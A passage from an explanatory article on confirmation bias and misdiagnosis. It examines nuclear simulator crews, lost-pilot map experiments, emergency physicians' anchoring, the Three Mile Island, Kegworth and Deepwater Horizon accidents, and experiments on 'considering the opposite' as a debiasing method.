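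All five crews tried to obtain local samples. To get one, a crew had to open sampling valves and send a field operator, a worker outside the control room whom the experimenters played over the phone. Crews 1 and 2 did both, but they never asked for the result, and they dropped the idea that generator 2 might be leaking. Crew 3 called the field operator before opening the valves and did not call back after opening them. The field operator eventually phoned to report radiation in both generators, and the crew promptly began to isolate generator 2, although the crew also used that generator for cooling.

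In crew 4, two members repeatedly suggested testing generator 2, but the unit supervisor, who directed the crew, disagreed, and the crew soon gave up the idea. Only crew 5 asked about generator 2 unprompted, made sure it got an answer, and acted on that answer. Its members spoke of the "ruptured steam generator or generators" when members of other crews were already referring to a single ruptured generator.

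Some crews changed their minds, but only about which generator was leaking. They first attributed the readings from generator 3 to shine, then decided that generator 3 was leaking and that the readings from generator 2 were shine. They revised their diagnosis in response to evidence but still assumed there was only one leak. That assumption had been correct for the eight minutes before generator 3 began to leak, so the crews needed to keep checking it.

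Andersen and colleagues interpret both the crews' commitment to early hypotheses and their search for evidence as confirmation bias. As an example of a one-sided search, they cite a member of crew 1 who wanted the chemistry staff to "back that up with local sample". Although the wording suggests someone looking for support, the sample was the right test. It could have exposed the second leak whatever the person hoped to find, but the crew failed because it never collected the result.

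### The second scenario and the limits of five crews

The second emergency began with a pump failure that served as a distraction. Valves then leaked in the system that removes leftover heat from the reactor, and after about 11 minutes one of its pipes broke and spilled reactor coolant onto the floor of another building. A smaller leak elsewhere made the main one harder to find. The procedures did not require the crews to locate the leaks, but the researchers thought it best to try.

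A former operator and trainer scored the crews from 1 to 5 on each important task. The table gives the averages.

| Crew | Recognised both damaged generators | Score, first scenario | Tried to locate the leaks | Score, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 3.8 | To a limited extent | 3.3 |
| 2 | No | 3.7 | Yes | 4.0 |
| 3 | Yes, after the field operator's call | 3.8 | No | 2.3 |
| 4 | No | 2.7 | No | 2.0 |
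| 5 | Yes | 4.7 | Yes | 2.5 |

Crew 3 decided early on that there was only one minor leak, and crew 4 thought there were too many places to look. Crew 1 tried to locate the leaks from control room readings without checking the readings against other sources. Crews 2 and 5 relied on field operators, and this extra work did not noticeably slow their progress through the procedures.

Crew 5 had the best score in the first scenario but came third in the second, although its diagnosis had not got worse. It scored 4.5 for identifying the leak in the heat removal system, higher than any other crew, but only 2 for the leak in the reactor's main cooling system and 1 for cooling the reactor. Like the other low-scoring crews, it did not wait long enough to see the effects of its actions, so it started new procedures based on misleading information. It then tried to compensate by repeating earlier procedures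 while carrying out later ones, which added to its workload. A crew can keep several hypotheses open and still do badly if it handles the feedback from its own actions poorly.

The average scores are therefore a weak measure of diagnosis, and even the score for identifying and isolating the damage in the first scenario is imperfect. Crew 2 scored 4 on that task despite missing one of the two leaks, while crew 3 eventually recognised both and scored 3.

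The five crews show that experienced, licensed operators can hold on to a single-fault explanation when a second fault is present and a decisive test is available, but the sample is too small to estimate how often this happens. If two of five crews recognise both leaks, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion runs from about 5% to 85%, even if we treat the crews as a random sample of all crews.

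The recordings also cannot show that crew 5's open-mindedness produced its high score in the first scenario. If the two were unrelated, the one crew that kept testing several hypotheses would still have had a one in five chance of scoring highest. Crew 5 also differed from the others in that it made few technical errors, held frequent meetings to share ideas, and had a supervisor who read each procedure aloud in full before anyone acted.

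The method of analysis also calls for caution. The first author began by reading an earlier report on the crews, partly to look for links to theory, and the team then compared the behaviour of high- and low-scoring crews. Someone who searches recordings for confirmation bias, knowing which crews did badly, may find more of it than there was. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that several of the same decisions could also have come from habits that worked at the operators' own plants. Training to follow procedures closely is another possible explanation. They call their findings exploratory, and the study is best read as a source of hypotheses about how misdiagnosis happens.

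### A larger simulator study

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) analysed many more cases, 38 in all, in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*. Up to 11 crews from each of two US nuclear plants faced two emergencies as part of their regular training. The participants included crews currently working shifts. The researchers wanted to know whether operators still need to understand a fault when they have detailed written procedures for handling it.

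In one type of emergency, reactor coolant leaked into a connected system. In the other, the steam generators lost their water supply, and a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system also leaked. The procedures for the second emergency gave no guidance on the leaking valve. Its symptoms were also easy to misread, because the crews' efforts to restore the water supply were cooling the reactor, and cooling could cause some of the same changes. A crew could find the leak only by realising that cooling did not explain everything it saw.

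This is much like the problem with the steam generators at Halden, yet most of the crews solved it by combining the symptoms to identify the leak. Two crews initially attributed the symptoms to cooling while the valve was still leaking, and decided not to start a safety system manually. Roth and colleagues report that in each scenario at least one crew, about 10% of those taking part, had difficulty finding the source of the problem and responding to it.

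The failure rate in a simulated emergency depends on how well its designers hide one fault behind another. The difference between about 10% of crews in difficulty and three in five missing a leak therefore does not mean that the American operators were less biased. Neither study can show how often operators misdiagnose real faults. The American result does show that most crews can look past a convenient explanation when it leaves some of the evidence unexplained.

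Roth and colleagues also found that crews differed in how actively they sought an explanation for unexpected readings and in whether they looked for one that covered all the symptoms. Asking what the current explanation leaves out is a useful check, but at Halden, one leak plus shine seemed to leave nothing out. Those crews needed to ask whether a different explanation would account for the same readings equally well.

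An earlier, smaller study suggests another reason people stop investigating. It compared crews of training instructors with the Cognitive Environment Simulation, a computer program that models how operators diagnose faults. On two versions of the coolant leak, the crews and the program used the same evidence and followed the same line of reasoning, but the program detected disturbances sooner and followed up their implications more thoroughly. The crews also had to carry out procedures, and they worked on the diagnosis mostly when the procedures required little effort.

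The crews at Halden that never asked for their sample results may have been in the same position. They stopped pursuing the samples after they started the emergency procedures, as one would expect if they were busy. The evidence does not show whether they were convinced that generator 2 was sound or had forgotten the samples. These problems probably need different remedies, because a reminder would help only a crew that had forgotten.

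Studies of bias in process control are scarce, according to *Cognitive heuristics and biases in process control and maintenance work* (2019), one of the first systematic reviews for nuclear plants. Its analysis of a simulator study at a Finnish plant found only a few misjudgments in which biases may have played a part.

### How lost pilots check their position

Aviation researchers have isolated one step of diagnosis, checking a hypothesis against evidence. Pilots learn that when they are lost, they should estimate their position from their flight plan, speed and last known location, and draw a circle around the estimated position on the map. They then compare the ground below with the map to check whether they are inside the circle.

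Gilbey and Hill (2012), in *Confirmation Bias in General Aviation Lost Procedures*, gave pilots, students and orienteers three map problems based on the lost procedure. Participants imagined that they were lost on a motorcycle, on a yacht or in a light aircraft, and a circle on the map showed where they thought they were. They could see three landscape features and had to pick the most useful one for deciding whether the circle was in the right place.

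In the yacht problem, as a later study describes it, participants could see a wide river mouth, small aircraft landing close behind a town, and a high peak to the north of the town. The river mouth and the aircraft fitted both the location circled on the map and the participants' true position. Only the peak could reveal the mistake, because the map showed no such peak at the circled location.

*If your plane gets lost you'd better hope there's an orienteer on board* (Jarrett, 2012) reports that the trainee pilots chose one of the two uninformative features more than 82% of the time, compared with the 67% expected by chance. Psychology students who had recently had a lecture on confirmation bias made the same error, and a short presentation about the bias did not help another group of trainee pilots. The 21 orienteers did much better, choosing the informative feature 67% of the time. They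 may have learned to look for mismatches between map and ground, or people who are good at this may be more likely to take up the sport.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Style and Flight Experience Influence on Confirmation Bias in Lost Procedures*, repeated the task in China with 34 students and 28 air force cadets. Participants chose the informative feature 19% of the time, and half never chose it. Flying experience helped only participants who were quicker at judging words than images, but the groups compared were small.

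Real experts do not seem to be immune either. Rowntree (2012), in *The Role of Experience in the Susceptibility to Confirmation Bias in Pilots*, tested 53 people on a similar task, including 30 pilots with up to 15,000 hours of flying time. She found no relationship between experience and performance, although with so few pilots she could have missed a modest one.

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues asked 26 other cadets to explain their choices, and sorted them by the strategy they described.

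| Strategy | Cadets | Informative features chosen, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick features that are large, obvious or close | 9 | 0.56 |
| Look for features that match the circled location | 11 | 0.09 |
| Rule out features that appear in several places on the map | 6 | 1.83 |

The six cadets in the last group made 11 of the 17 informative choices. They were in effect asking how likely each feature would be if they were somewhere else, which is the part of the likelihood ratio that people tend to neglect. The cadets explained their choices only after making them, so the explanations may not describe how they decided, but the differences between the groups are large.

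The table also suggests that low scores on this task overstate confirmation bias. Only 11 of the 26 cadets said they had looked for a match with the circle. Another nine preferred conspicuous landmarks, and this preference often led them to the wrong feature even without any attachment to the hypothesis. Rowntree found a similar preference for large or man-made objects among her experienced pilots. It may be a good preference in a real aircraft, since a pilot can easily misjudge a faint track or a distant hill.

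The task also differs from real navigation because the participants already knew that they could see all three features, so they were judging which piece of evidence mattered most. A lost pilot has to decide where to look before knowing what is there, while also flying the aircraft. The experiments therefore show that people often fail to recognise a diagnostic observation when they have one, but they provide less evidence about how pilots search for one.

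In a related study reported in The Psychologist, Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey examined how pilots decide whether to fly. One serious reason not to take off should outweigh any number of reassuring signs, but the pilots were just as likely to rely on reassuring evidence as on evidence against flying.

### Emergency physicians and heart failure

The simulator studies had few crews, and the map problems were hypothetical. Hospital records contain many more real decisions but show less of the reasoning behind them. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, used the records of about 108,000 patients who came to emergency departments at US veterans' hospitals between 2011 and 2018. All were short of breath and had congestive heart failure, a condition in which the heart pumps too weakly.

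Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but so does a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can be fatal. Before a physician sees the patient, hospital staff write down the reason for the visit. Ly and colleagues asked whether mentioning heart failure in this note, rather than only a broader reason such as shortness of breath, made physicians less likely to test for a clot.

Physicians tested about 13% of all the patients for a clot, but the rate was 4.6 percentage points lower when the note mentioned heart failure, after adjustment for other differences between patients. When physicians did test these patients, they took about 15 minutes longer. These patients were also less likely to be diagnosed with a clot in the emergency department. Over the following weeks, however, the share who turned out to have had one did not differ significantly between the two groups.

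Physicians would be right to test less if the note identified patients who were less likely to have a clot, but the similar final rates suggest that it did not, or not by much. Only about 1% of the patients had a clot, however, so the comparison is imprecise, and a hospital that tests less may also find fewer clots.

Nobody assigned the notes at random, so something other than the notes may explain part of the difference. JournalFeed, a service that summarises medical research, points out that 43.6% of patients in one group had previously been hospitalised for worsening heart failure, compared with 25.5% in the other. If the first group was the one whose notes mentioned heart failure, as seems likely, those patients may have arrived with more obvious signs of it. Ly and colleagues could adjust for recorded differences, but not for what the staff saw and did not write down. Physicians also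 order some of the tests the study counted for reasons other than a suspected clot.

Ly and colleagues call the effect anchoring, but the note contained no number, so the effect is closer to early commitment. Martínez and Martínez point out that electronic records prominently display triage classifications and earlier diagnoses. They leave open whether these act as neutral reference points or suggest a hypothesis to confirm.

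The note was true, since every patient did have heart failure. But a patient can have both heart failure and a clot, just as generators 2 and 3 could both be leaking, so confirming heart failure does little to rule out a clot. A physician who asks only whether heart failure could explain the breathlessness will usually be right to answer yes, but may still miss a life-threatening clot.

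## Wrong diagnoses in accidents

After a major accident, investigators can reconstruct a diagnosis in far more detail than hospital records allow, because they have instrument recordings and often testimony from the people involved. The official inquiries into Three Mile Island, Kegworth and Deepwater Horizon describe experienced crews who held on to a mistaken belief despite evidence against it, which looks like confirmation bias. All three crews also had misleading readings and gaps in their training, and at least two were very busy, so the bias matters only if it explains something that these problems do not.

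### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor's cooling water heated up and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let some of the water and steam out, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for two hours and 22 minutes.

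A light on the control panel showed that the power used to open the valve was off, so the operators assumed that the valve had closed. But the light showed only the command sent to the valve. It would have looked the same whether the valve had closed or jammed open, so the likelihood ratio between those two possibilities was 1.

The water level in the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds part water and part steam, was even more misleading. Operators used it to judge how much water the whole cooling system held. As water escaped, the pressure fell until the water in the reactor began to boil. The steam pushed water from the reactor into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the system was losing water.

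The operators' training had taught them to prevent the system from "going solid", or filling completely with water, because that would make the pressure hard to control. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator, Edward Frederick, shut one pump down and cut the flow from the other to under 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that the rising water level made him think the pumps were adding too much. If the operators had left these pumps running, the accident would have been minor.

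| What the operators observed | How they understood it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| The valve's power was off | The relief valve had closed | The valve had stuck open |
| The pressurizer level was high | The system had plenty of water | Steam was pushing water out of the reactor |
| The pressure was low | They could not reconcile it with the high level | Water was escaping |
| The drain pipe from the valve was hot | Heat remained from when the valve had opened | Steam and water were still flowing through it |
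| Water was collecting in the reactor building | They did not know its source | It was coming from the open valve |
| The main cooling pumps were shaking | The pumps might be damaged | They were pumping steam as well as water |

The drain pipe's temperature is the best evidence of confirmation bias. One emergency procedure listed a pipe temperature of 200°F as a sign of an open relief valve, and another required operators to close the block valve, a backup, at 130°F. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, recalled readings of around 230°F, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. Zewe thought the pipe was still hot from the relief valve's brief opening and would take time to cool.

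That explanation was reasonable at first, but leftover heat fades, so the longer the pipe stayed hot, the stronger the evidence that fluid was still flowing through an open valve. The operators had also learned to expect a hot pipe, because a slight leak kept it near 200°F in normal operation. They may have dismissed the reading because it conflicted with their belief that the valve was closed, or because high readings had so often been false alarms.

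In other ways, the operators did not behave like people defending a favoured theory. They knew that something was badly wrong, and later said they had faced a combination of events they had never met in the plant or in training. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. The operators also discovered that closed valves were keeping emergency water from the steam generators. This second fault had no significant effect on the outcome, but it distracted them from the first.

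The President's Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the procedures for a loss of cooling water and for operating the pressurizer were inadequate. In 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, and the pressurizer level had risen there too. According to BTW Media, the operators at Davis-Besse also interrupted the emergency water supply before closing the block valve. The similar mistake by a different crew suggests that the design and training were largely responsible, but it doesn't rule out confirmation bias, which could affect any crew.

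The President's Commission found that managers and engineers also had difficulty working out what was happening. The original operators' early commitment to a diagnosis cannot fully explain this, since people who arrived later had made no such commitment. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 a.m. and immediately noticed that the high level and low pressure did not fit together, but the block valve stayed open for another hour and a half.

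The operators finally closed the block valve at 6:22 a.m., and the pressure began to rise. It is uncertain whose idea this was. Shortly after 6 a.m., the manufacturer's representative had asked by telephone whether the valve was shut, and someone in the control room had answered that it was. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing it, but also that the operators closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. The first account suggests that a newcomer saw what the crew had missed, while in the second the crew tried the valve without a new diagnosis.

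Misleading instruments and poor training can explain most of the error at Three Mile Island. Confirmation bias may have helped the operators dismiss the hot pipe, but they were also used to the pipe always being hot, and nobody can separate the two influences.

### Kegworth

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing on its way from London to Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The pilots felt heavy vibration and smelled burning. They shut down the right engine, which was working normally. The left engine failed as they were about to land, and the aircraft hit a motorway embankment near Kegworth. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

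*Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990), the official account, records that when the captain asked which engine was causing the trouble, the first officer replied, "It's the le… it's the right one." The captain told him to throttle back the right engine 19 seconds after the vibration began. The first officer could not later remember what he had seen on the instruments. Tests found no defect in the main engine display, but the left engine's fluctuating readings had steadied for about six seconds, and he may have looked at them then.

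The captain said afterwards that he had suspected the right engine because he thought the smoke was coming from the passenger cabin, which he believed got most of its air from that engine, though some came from the left. Trimble doubts that this reasoning had much influence in so short a time, and thinks the captain more probably trusted the first officer. The original mistake is poor evidence of confirmation bias, because neither pilot seems to have had a settled hypothesis to protect. Trimble attributes the mistake to the pilots acting too quickly, contrary to their training.

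The shuddering stopped within two seconds of the pilots throttling back the right engine, although that engine was not at fault. Their action probably did stop it, because they had first disconnected the autothrottle, a device that automatically adjusted the power of both engines. The damaged left engine was surging, meaning that the airflow through it kept breaking down, and even a small change in the power demanded can determine whether an engine recovers from this.

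Even a perfect reasoner could have been misled by this. Suppose the pilots were 70% sure that the right engine was damaged. If they were correct, throttling it back would stop the shuddering 95% of the time. If the left engine was damaged, they might expect the shuddering to stop at that moment only 2% of the time. The odds for the right engine become

(0.70 / 0.30) × (0.95 / 0.02) = 111 to 1

or 99%. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why the pilots could become almost certain without any bias in how they weighed the evidence. Besnard, Greathead and Baxter's 2004 analysis of the accident emphasises the same problem. When an expected event follows an action, people can take it as confirmation that they understand the system, even though it happened for another reason.

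The pilots still had time to discover the mistake, because they did not shut the right engine down completely until two minutes and seven seconds after the vibration began. The left engine's fuel flow was erratic, and its vibration gauge stayed at maximum for about three minutes. Neither pilot remembered seeing the high vibration reading.

This has good explanations other than confirmation bias. Vibration gauges on older aircraft had been so unreliable that airlines had removed them from several types. The captain rarely looked at them, and his training had not covered how much better the newer ones were. The pointer was small and had no warning light, and a larger display of the same colour was close to it. British Midland had trained both pilots on the new instruments in a one-day course, without a simulator fitted with them.

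The pilots were also busy talking to air traffic control and their company, working through checklists and preparing to land at an unplanned airport. The first officer spent two minutes trying unsuccessfully to reprogram the flight computer. About seven minutes after the vibration began, the captain started to review what had happened, asking what indications they had actually had. A radio message interrupted him, and he did not return to the question.

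One exchange does resemble the experiments on how people choose questions. After the shutdown, the captain asked the senior cabin attendant whether there had been smoke in the cabin, and the attendant said yes. The captain may have taken this as support for his diagnosis, but smoke from either engine could have reached the cabin. Asking whether anyone had seen anything unusual outside would have been much more informative, because many passengers and three cabin attendants had seen signs of fire from the left engine. But the captain may have just wanted to know about conditions in the cabin rather than test his diagnosis.

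The captain then told the passengers that there had been trouble with the right engine. Some who had seen fire on the left were puzzled, but none told the cabin crew. The three attendants who had also seen the fire said they had not heard the captain mention the right engine. The pilots therefore never heard about the fire on the left, which was some of the strongest evidence against their diagnosis.

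One contrary observation might not have been enough to change the diagnosis. Suppose the pilots had noticed the vibration gauge and thought its reading was 19 times as likely if the left engine was damaged than if the right one was. That would have reduced the odds that the right engine was the damaged one from 111 to 1 to about 6 to 1, a probability of 85%. A second independent observation of the same strength, such as a report of flames, would have reduced the probability to 24%.

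Two similar failures in June 1989 allow a rough comparison. Fan blades broke on two other Boeing 737-400s with the same type of engine, one belonging to Dan Air and the other to British Midland. High vibration readings helped both crews identify the damaged engine, and both landed safely. The Dan Air captain said that all the other engine instruments had looked alike. Pilots could therefore diagnose the failure correctly from the instruments, at least if they consulted the vibration gauges.

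These successes do not show that the Kegworth pilots were more biased. The June crews probably knew about the earlier accident, and investigators had published a bulletin about it in March. In the Dan Air case, the vibration was also stronger and continued after the crew shut the engine down. Neither crew throttled back a healthy engine and felt the shuddering stop, as the Kegworth pilots had.

### Deepwater Horizon

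On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig was preparing to leave a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. Cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out. To test the cement, the crew lowered the pressure inside the well and watched for signs that anything was flowing in. A few hours later the well blew out, and the explosion killed 11 workers.

According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, the crew released the pressure from the drill pipe three times. Each time it climbed back, finally to 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi), whereas in a sealed well it would have stayed low. The crew then tested a second pipe, the kill line, which led to the same part of the well. The pressure in the kill line stayed at zero for 30 minutes, and the crew accepted this as a successful test, although the pressure in the drill pipe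 was still 1,400 psi.

The two pipes should have given the same reading because they opened into the same well. Something had probably blocked the kill line, possibly a thick fluid that the crew had pumped into the well earlier. The crew had reason to suspect that some of this fluid was in the wrong place, because they had seen the fluid level above a rubber seal fall.

They had attributed that fall to a leak in the seal. According to CSB (2016), a report by the US Chemical Safety Board, they would readily have accepted this explanation because the well had passed a different pressure test earlier that day and such leaks were not uncommon. After the crew tightened the seal, however, the pressure in the drill pipe rose again.

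BP witnesses said that a supervisor from Transocean, which owned the rig, then blamed the pressure on a "bladder effect". On this theory, heavy fluid above the seal was pressing on it and raising the pressure below. Every industry expert the investigators consulted said no such effect exists. Even if it did, releasing the pressure should have eliminated the effect.

Whether this was confirmation bias depends largely on where that explanation came from. Suppose the crew began 95% sure that the cement had sealed the well. In a sealed well, 1,400 psi on the drill pipe should be very rare, say 1%, while zero on the kill line is almost certain, say 99%. In a leaking well, the high reading is likely, say 95%, and the zero requires a blocked line, say 10%. Together, the two readings raise the probability of a leak from 5% to

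(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 34%

which is much too high to continue. But someone who sincerely thinks that the bladder effect produces such pressures in half of all sealed wells will conclude that the probability of a leak is only 1%. The calculation is correct in both cases, and the false belief about wells makes the difference.

If the supervisor had believed in the bladder effect for years, the main problem was faulty knowledge, but if the crew accepted it because it let them count the test as a success, they showed confirmation bias. The National Commission's view is closer to the second interpretation. It concluded that the people on the rig appeared to assume the cement was good and "kept running tests and proposing explanations until they convinced themselves".

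However, the supervisor reportedly said that this happened all the time, and the driller that he had seen it before. One of BP's two managers on the rig still defended the theory a week after the blowout, which suggests he believed it, though he also had an interest in defending his decision. The other had kept asking about the 1,400 psi for so long that the crew found it funny. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for the test, and nobody had calculated in advance what pressures to expect.

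The testimony is too incomplete to settle the matter. Several of those involved died, and both BP managers declined to speak to the investigators, who relied partly on notes from BP's own interviews. Transocean disputes the BP witnesses' accounts. Even so, this case resembles the experiments more closely than Three Mile Island does, because the crew knew about the unwelcome reading, discussed it at length and found a reason to discount it.

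### The problem of hindsight

An investigator who knows the outcome can make almost any mistaken belief look like a bias. Anyone who keeps a wrong diagnosis must have missed the contrary evidence, misunderstood it or given it too little weight. If every such case counts as confirmation bias, the term restates the error without explaining it.

Accident inquiries also leave out the occasions when the same reasoning worked. Suppose the drain pipe at a plant runs hot 200 times, and 199 of those times the cause is a harmless leak. Operators who always dismiss the reading will be right 99.5% of the time, but an inquiry will examine only the one time they were wrong. Always dismissing the reading may still be too risky, as in the solvent leak example, but that doesn't make their estimate of the probability biased.

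To answer the objection, researchers would need evidence that people treated the same information differently because of what they already believed. They could test this in a simulator by giving some crews an early clue that a valve is closed and others an early clue that it is open, then showing them all the same later readings. If the early clues were informative, the two groups' judgments should still differ somewhat under Bayes' rule, so only the part of the difference that the clues did not justify would be bias.

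Such an experiment should also test whether crews distrust a gauge only when its reading conflicts with their diagnosis, since a crew that always distrusts it may just be badly informed. The people judging the crews' reasoning should see recordings only up to the moment of decision and should not know the real fault or how the event ended.

To study wrong diagnoses outside simulators, researchers need cases that ended well. Baxter (2000), in *State Misinterpretation in Flight Crew Behaviour*, notes that misreadings of a system's state are rare and cannot be observed directly, which makes data hard to collect. Baxter therefore used aviation incident reports from a NASA database. Incident reports provide many more cases than major accidents do, but their writers also know the outcome and may remember their reasoning as tidier than it was.

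Recordings made at the time avoid that problem. The best such evidence from the three accidents comes from Kegworth, where the cockpit voice recorder captured what the pilots said before they knew they were wrong. The captain later recalled that throttling back the right engine had reduced the smoke, but on the recording the first officer says soon after the engine was throttled back that they still had smoke. The smoke may have thinned without disappearing, or the captain's memory may have shifted to fit what he believed.

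The recorder could not show where the pilots were looking. If they saw the left engine's vibration gauge at its maximum and dismissed it because they had already blamed the right engine, that would be strong evidence of confirmation bias. But they may never have looked at the gauge because experience and training had given them no reason to, in which case confirmation bias is not needed to explain why they missed the reading. The captain's account of his habits favours the second possibility, but only a record of the pilots' eye movements could have settled the question.

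## Considering the opposite: the method and its tests

Considering the opposite means asking, before judging, why the current belief or number might be wrong. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* describes it as people asking themselves how they would know if they were wrong. The captain at Kegworth was doing something similar when he began to review which indications the crew had actually received.

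Psychologists have tested the method on confirmation bias, overconfidence and anchoring. It reduced the bias in most of these experiments, though sometimes only partly, and it can also introduce new errors.

### Why telling people to be fair is not enough

Considering the opposite gives people a specific task they can do even if they don't believe they are biased. Telling them to be fair is simpler, but it gives them little to do. Confirmation bias mostly happens without people noticing, so those it affects usually think they are already being fair.

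Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared the two approaches in two experiments. One used evidence on capital punishment, as in the 1979 experiment on biased assimilation. The experimenters told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. For example, a supporter of capital punishment might object that a study finding no deterrence had compared too few states. They would then ask whether the same flaw would have bothered them in a study that found deterrence.

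The other experiment was about how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Snyder and Swann had found that people testing whether someone is an extrovert often ask questions that an introvert could answer almost as well. Someone who also considers that the person might be an introvert is more likely to notice that the answers won't show which the person is.

Lord and colleagues tested 150 people, using both explicit instructions and materials that made the opposite possibility more prominent. In both experiments, getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair.

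The comparison with the instruction to be unbiased also helps rule out the possibility that participants were just trying to please the experimenters. That instruction makes it obvious what the experimenters hope to see, so if participants had only been trying to please them, it should have worked at least as well as the instruction to consider the opposite.

### Reasons against one's own answer

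An earlier experiment tested a similar idea on overconfidence. People are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers they call 80% certain are correct. The share is usually lower, and in some studies people were wrong about 20% of the time when they said they were completely certain.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people pay too much attention to the evidence for the answer they have chosen. They gave 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants answered ten questions in the normal way, giving the probability that each answer was right. For another ten, they first listed every reason they could think of for and against both answers.

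In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote only one or two reasons. The table shows overconfidence (the average stated probability minus the percentage of correct answers) in both experiments.

| Reasons people wrote | Overconfidence without reasons (percentage points) | Overconfidence with reasons (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| All they could find, for and against both answers | 9.1 | 2.8 |
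| One for their answer | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| One against their answer | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| One for and one against | 6.7 | 5.7 |

Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, presumably because people were already thinking of one. This result also suggests that the benefit in the first experiment did not come from extra effort, since finding a supporting reason takes effort too. Of the three groups in the second experiment, only the people who wrote a reason against their answer became significantly better calibrated. Their improvement was modest. It was significant on a measure that squares the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence, but the fall in overconfidence shown in the table could have been due to chance.

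The people who wrote one reason of each kind should also have improved, but they did not improve significantly. Their contrary reasons often only qualified the supporting ones. Asking 44 other people to write a reason for each answer before choosing did not help either. An operator who writes "probably the pump, although the current is normal" may therefore gain little, because the objection only qualifies the case for the pump.

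Many people found it difficult to argue against themselves. Koriat and colleagues excluded 11 of the 66 people in that group from the main analysis because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons. The improvement remained significant with them included.

*Categorical Confidence* (1983) suggests that these results may arise because people simply take a request for contrary reasons as a hint to lower their stated probabilities. They would then seem better calibrated without having a better sense of what they know.

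Some of the 1980 results fit this explanation. When people listed all their reasons, their confidence in an answer correlated with the strength of the reasons for it (0.56) but not with the strength of the reasons against it. Writing down objections seems to have made people less confident in general, but strong objections did not reduce their confidence more than weak ones. The share of correct answers also rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, which a hint could not explain, but this increase could have been chance.

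The distinction matters for diagnosis. If an operator lowers their confidence in every diagnosis by 10 percentage points, their stated probabilities may become more accurate on average, but they will be no better at recognising which diagnoses are wrong.

Koriat and colleagues concluded that working harder helps little unless people use the effort to look for contrary reasons. They saw the same pattern in research on hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. Neither urging people to try harder nor warning them about the bias reduced it, but having them write how they would have explained an event that did not happen reduced it greatly.

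### Car experts and a suggested price

Warnings don't do much against anchoring either. In 1996 Timothy Wilson and colleagues told people that an anchor might distort their estimates and in which direction, but the effect did not shrink.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, argue that to correct an estimate directly, people have to know how far the anchor has moved it, and they rarely do. Considering the opposite avoids this problem because people only have to think of reasons why the anchor is wrong. If selective accessibility is correct, those reasons should balance the one-sided facts the anchor has brought to mind.

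Mussweiler and colleagues tested this on 44 mechanics and 16 car dealers, who all had more than five years' experience and did not know they were in an experiment. An experimenter drove to each expert's workplace in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett that had done 160,000 kilometres. He said that his girlfriend had dented it and that he wanted to know whether it was worth repairing. The experts could inspect the car, and the prospect of a repair job gave them a reason to take the question seriously.

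The experimenter told some of the experts that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 German marks, and told the others about 5,000. He asked each expert whether that was too high or too low. He then told half of the experts that a friend thought the price was too low (if he had said 2,800) or too high (if he had said 5,000), and asked them for reasons against the price he had given. Finally, all the experts estimated what the car was worth.

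| | Estimate after 2,800 marks | Estimate after 5,000 marks | Gap | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No counterarguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 | 0.47 |
| Counterarguments | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 | 0.16 |

Without counterarguments, the experts were about as susceptible to anchoring as the estate agents who had valued a house. Giving counterarguments reduced the gap by two-thirds. The remaining gap of 347 marks could have been due to chance, though it was in the direction expected from anchoring.

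The size of this reduction is very uncertain because each of the four groups had only 15 experts. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published statistics, runs from about 20 to 1,370 marks, so the method may have had almost no effect or may have eliminated anchoring entirely.

Another problem is that only the experts who gave counterarguments heard that the friend thought the price was wrong, and in which direction. They could reasonably have adjusted their estimates on that basis alone, so part of the reduction may have come from the friend's opinion rather than from their own arguments.

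Mussweiler and colleagues considered a related explanation, that the experts had stayed close to the suggested price out of politeness. A mechanic might not want to tell a customer that his car is worth much less than he thinks, but might feel free to once the customer asks for objections. But a polite mechanic would have no reason to stay close to a low price, since few owners would mind hearing that their car is worth more, and the counterarguments moved estimates after the low price as well as the high one.

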